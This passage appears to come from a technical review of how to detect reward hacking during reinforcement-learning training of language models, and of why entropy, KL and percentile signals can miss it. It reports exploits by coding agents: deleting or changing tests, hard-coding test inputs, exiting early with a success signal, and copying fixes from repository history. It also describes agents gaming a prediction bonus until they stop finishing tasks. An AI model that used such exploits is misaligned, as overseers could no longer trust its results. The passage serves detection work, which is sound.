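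The logged average entropy can also hide differences in the few tokens that decide the outcome. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), rewarded and penalised responses differed in entropy only among the most uncertain tokens. Plotting percentiles of token entropy, as Wang, Yu and colleagues do, makes such differences easier to see. Percentile plots don't help detect a very short exploit, since one token in a 1,000-token response affects only the top 0.1% of the distribution.

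Many uncertain tokens don't affect the result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's". Instead of relying on entropy, the paper proposes replacing a token, generating several continuations and checking whether the results change. This is too slow to do for every token in training, but practical for a few suspicious responses. KL divergence has the same weakness as average entropy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a model can exploit a rare feature with very little effect on the overall KL penalty.

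A search for known tricks can also miss an exploit because of the form it takes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists software repair agents that change or delete tests, write code for specific test inputs, or exit early with a success signal, but it focuses on an exploit that is harder to detect. If the repository still contains history from after the bug was fixed, the agent can look up the official solution and copy it. The copied code is correct, so it passes hidden tests and would pass a second checker. The exploit shows only in the commands the agent ran, or in a lower score on repositories without that later history.

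### When an exploit leads to a collapse

Exploration failure and reward hacking can occur in the same run. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's average training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds, while its scores on outside benchmarks collapsed after the second. In the fifth round, the four responses to each prompt became nearly identical and the gradient shrank from about 0.15 to 0.003. An engineer who saw only the fifth round would diagnose an exploration failure and might raise the entropy, even though the reward had stopped measuring the goal long before that round.

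Yu Wang's experiments show how exploration failure can lead to reward hacking, which then makes exploration worse. The agents earned 10 points for completing a household task and a small bonus, weighted by 0.1, for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, these bonuses made up much of the difference between responses, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned them into advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. Training therefore pushed the agents towards situations they could predict easily, which made success rarer and produced more all-failed groups.

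The 4-billion-parameter agent improved until about step 25, and by step 85 it had stopped completing tasks. Its predictions were perfect, and it used all 50 moves in every episode. When Yu Wang trained the agent from the start without dividing by the standard deviation and changed nothing else, it finished with a success rate of 51.6%, about the same as without the prediction reward.

The final traces would have helped little in finding the cause. Entropy had recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 in models of three sizes, so it no longer showed any sign of a collapse. The useful evidence was in the separate records of prediction accuracy and task success, which began to diverge while the agent was still completing some tasks.
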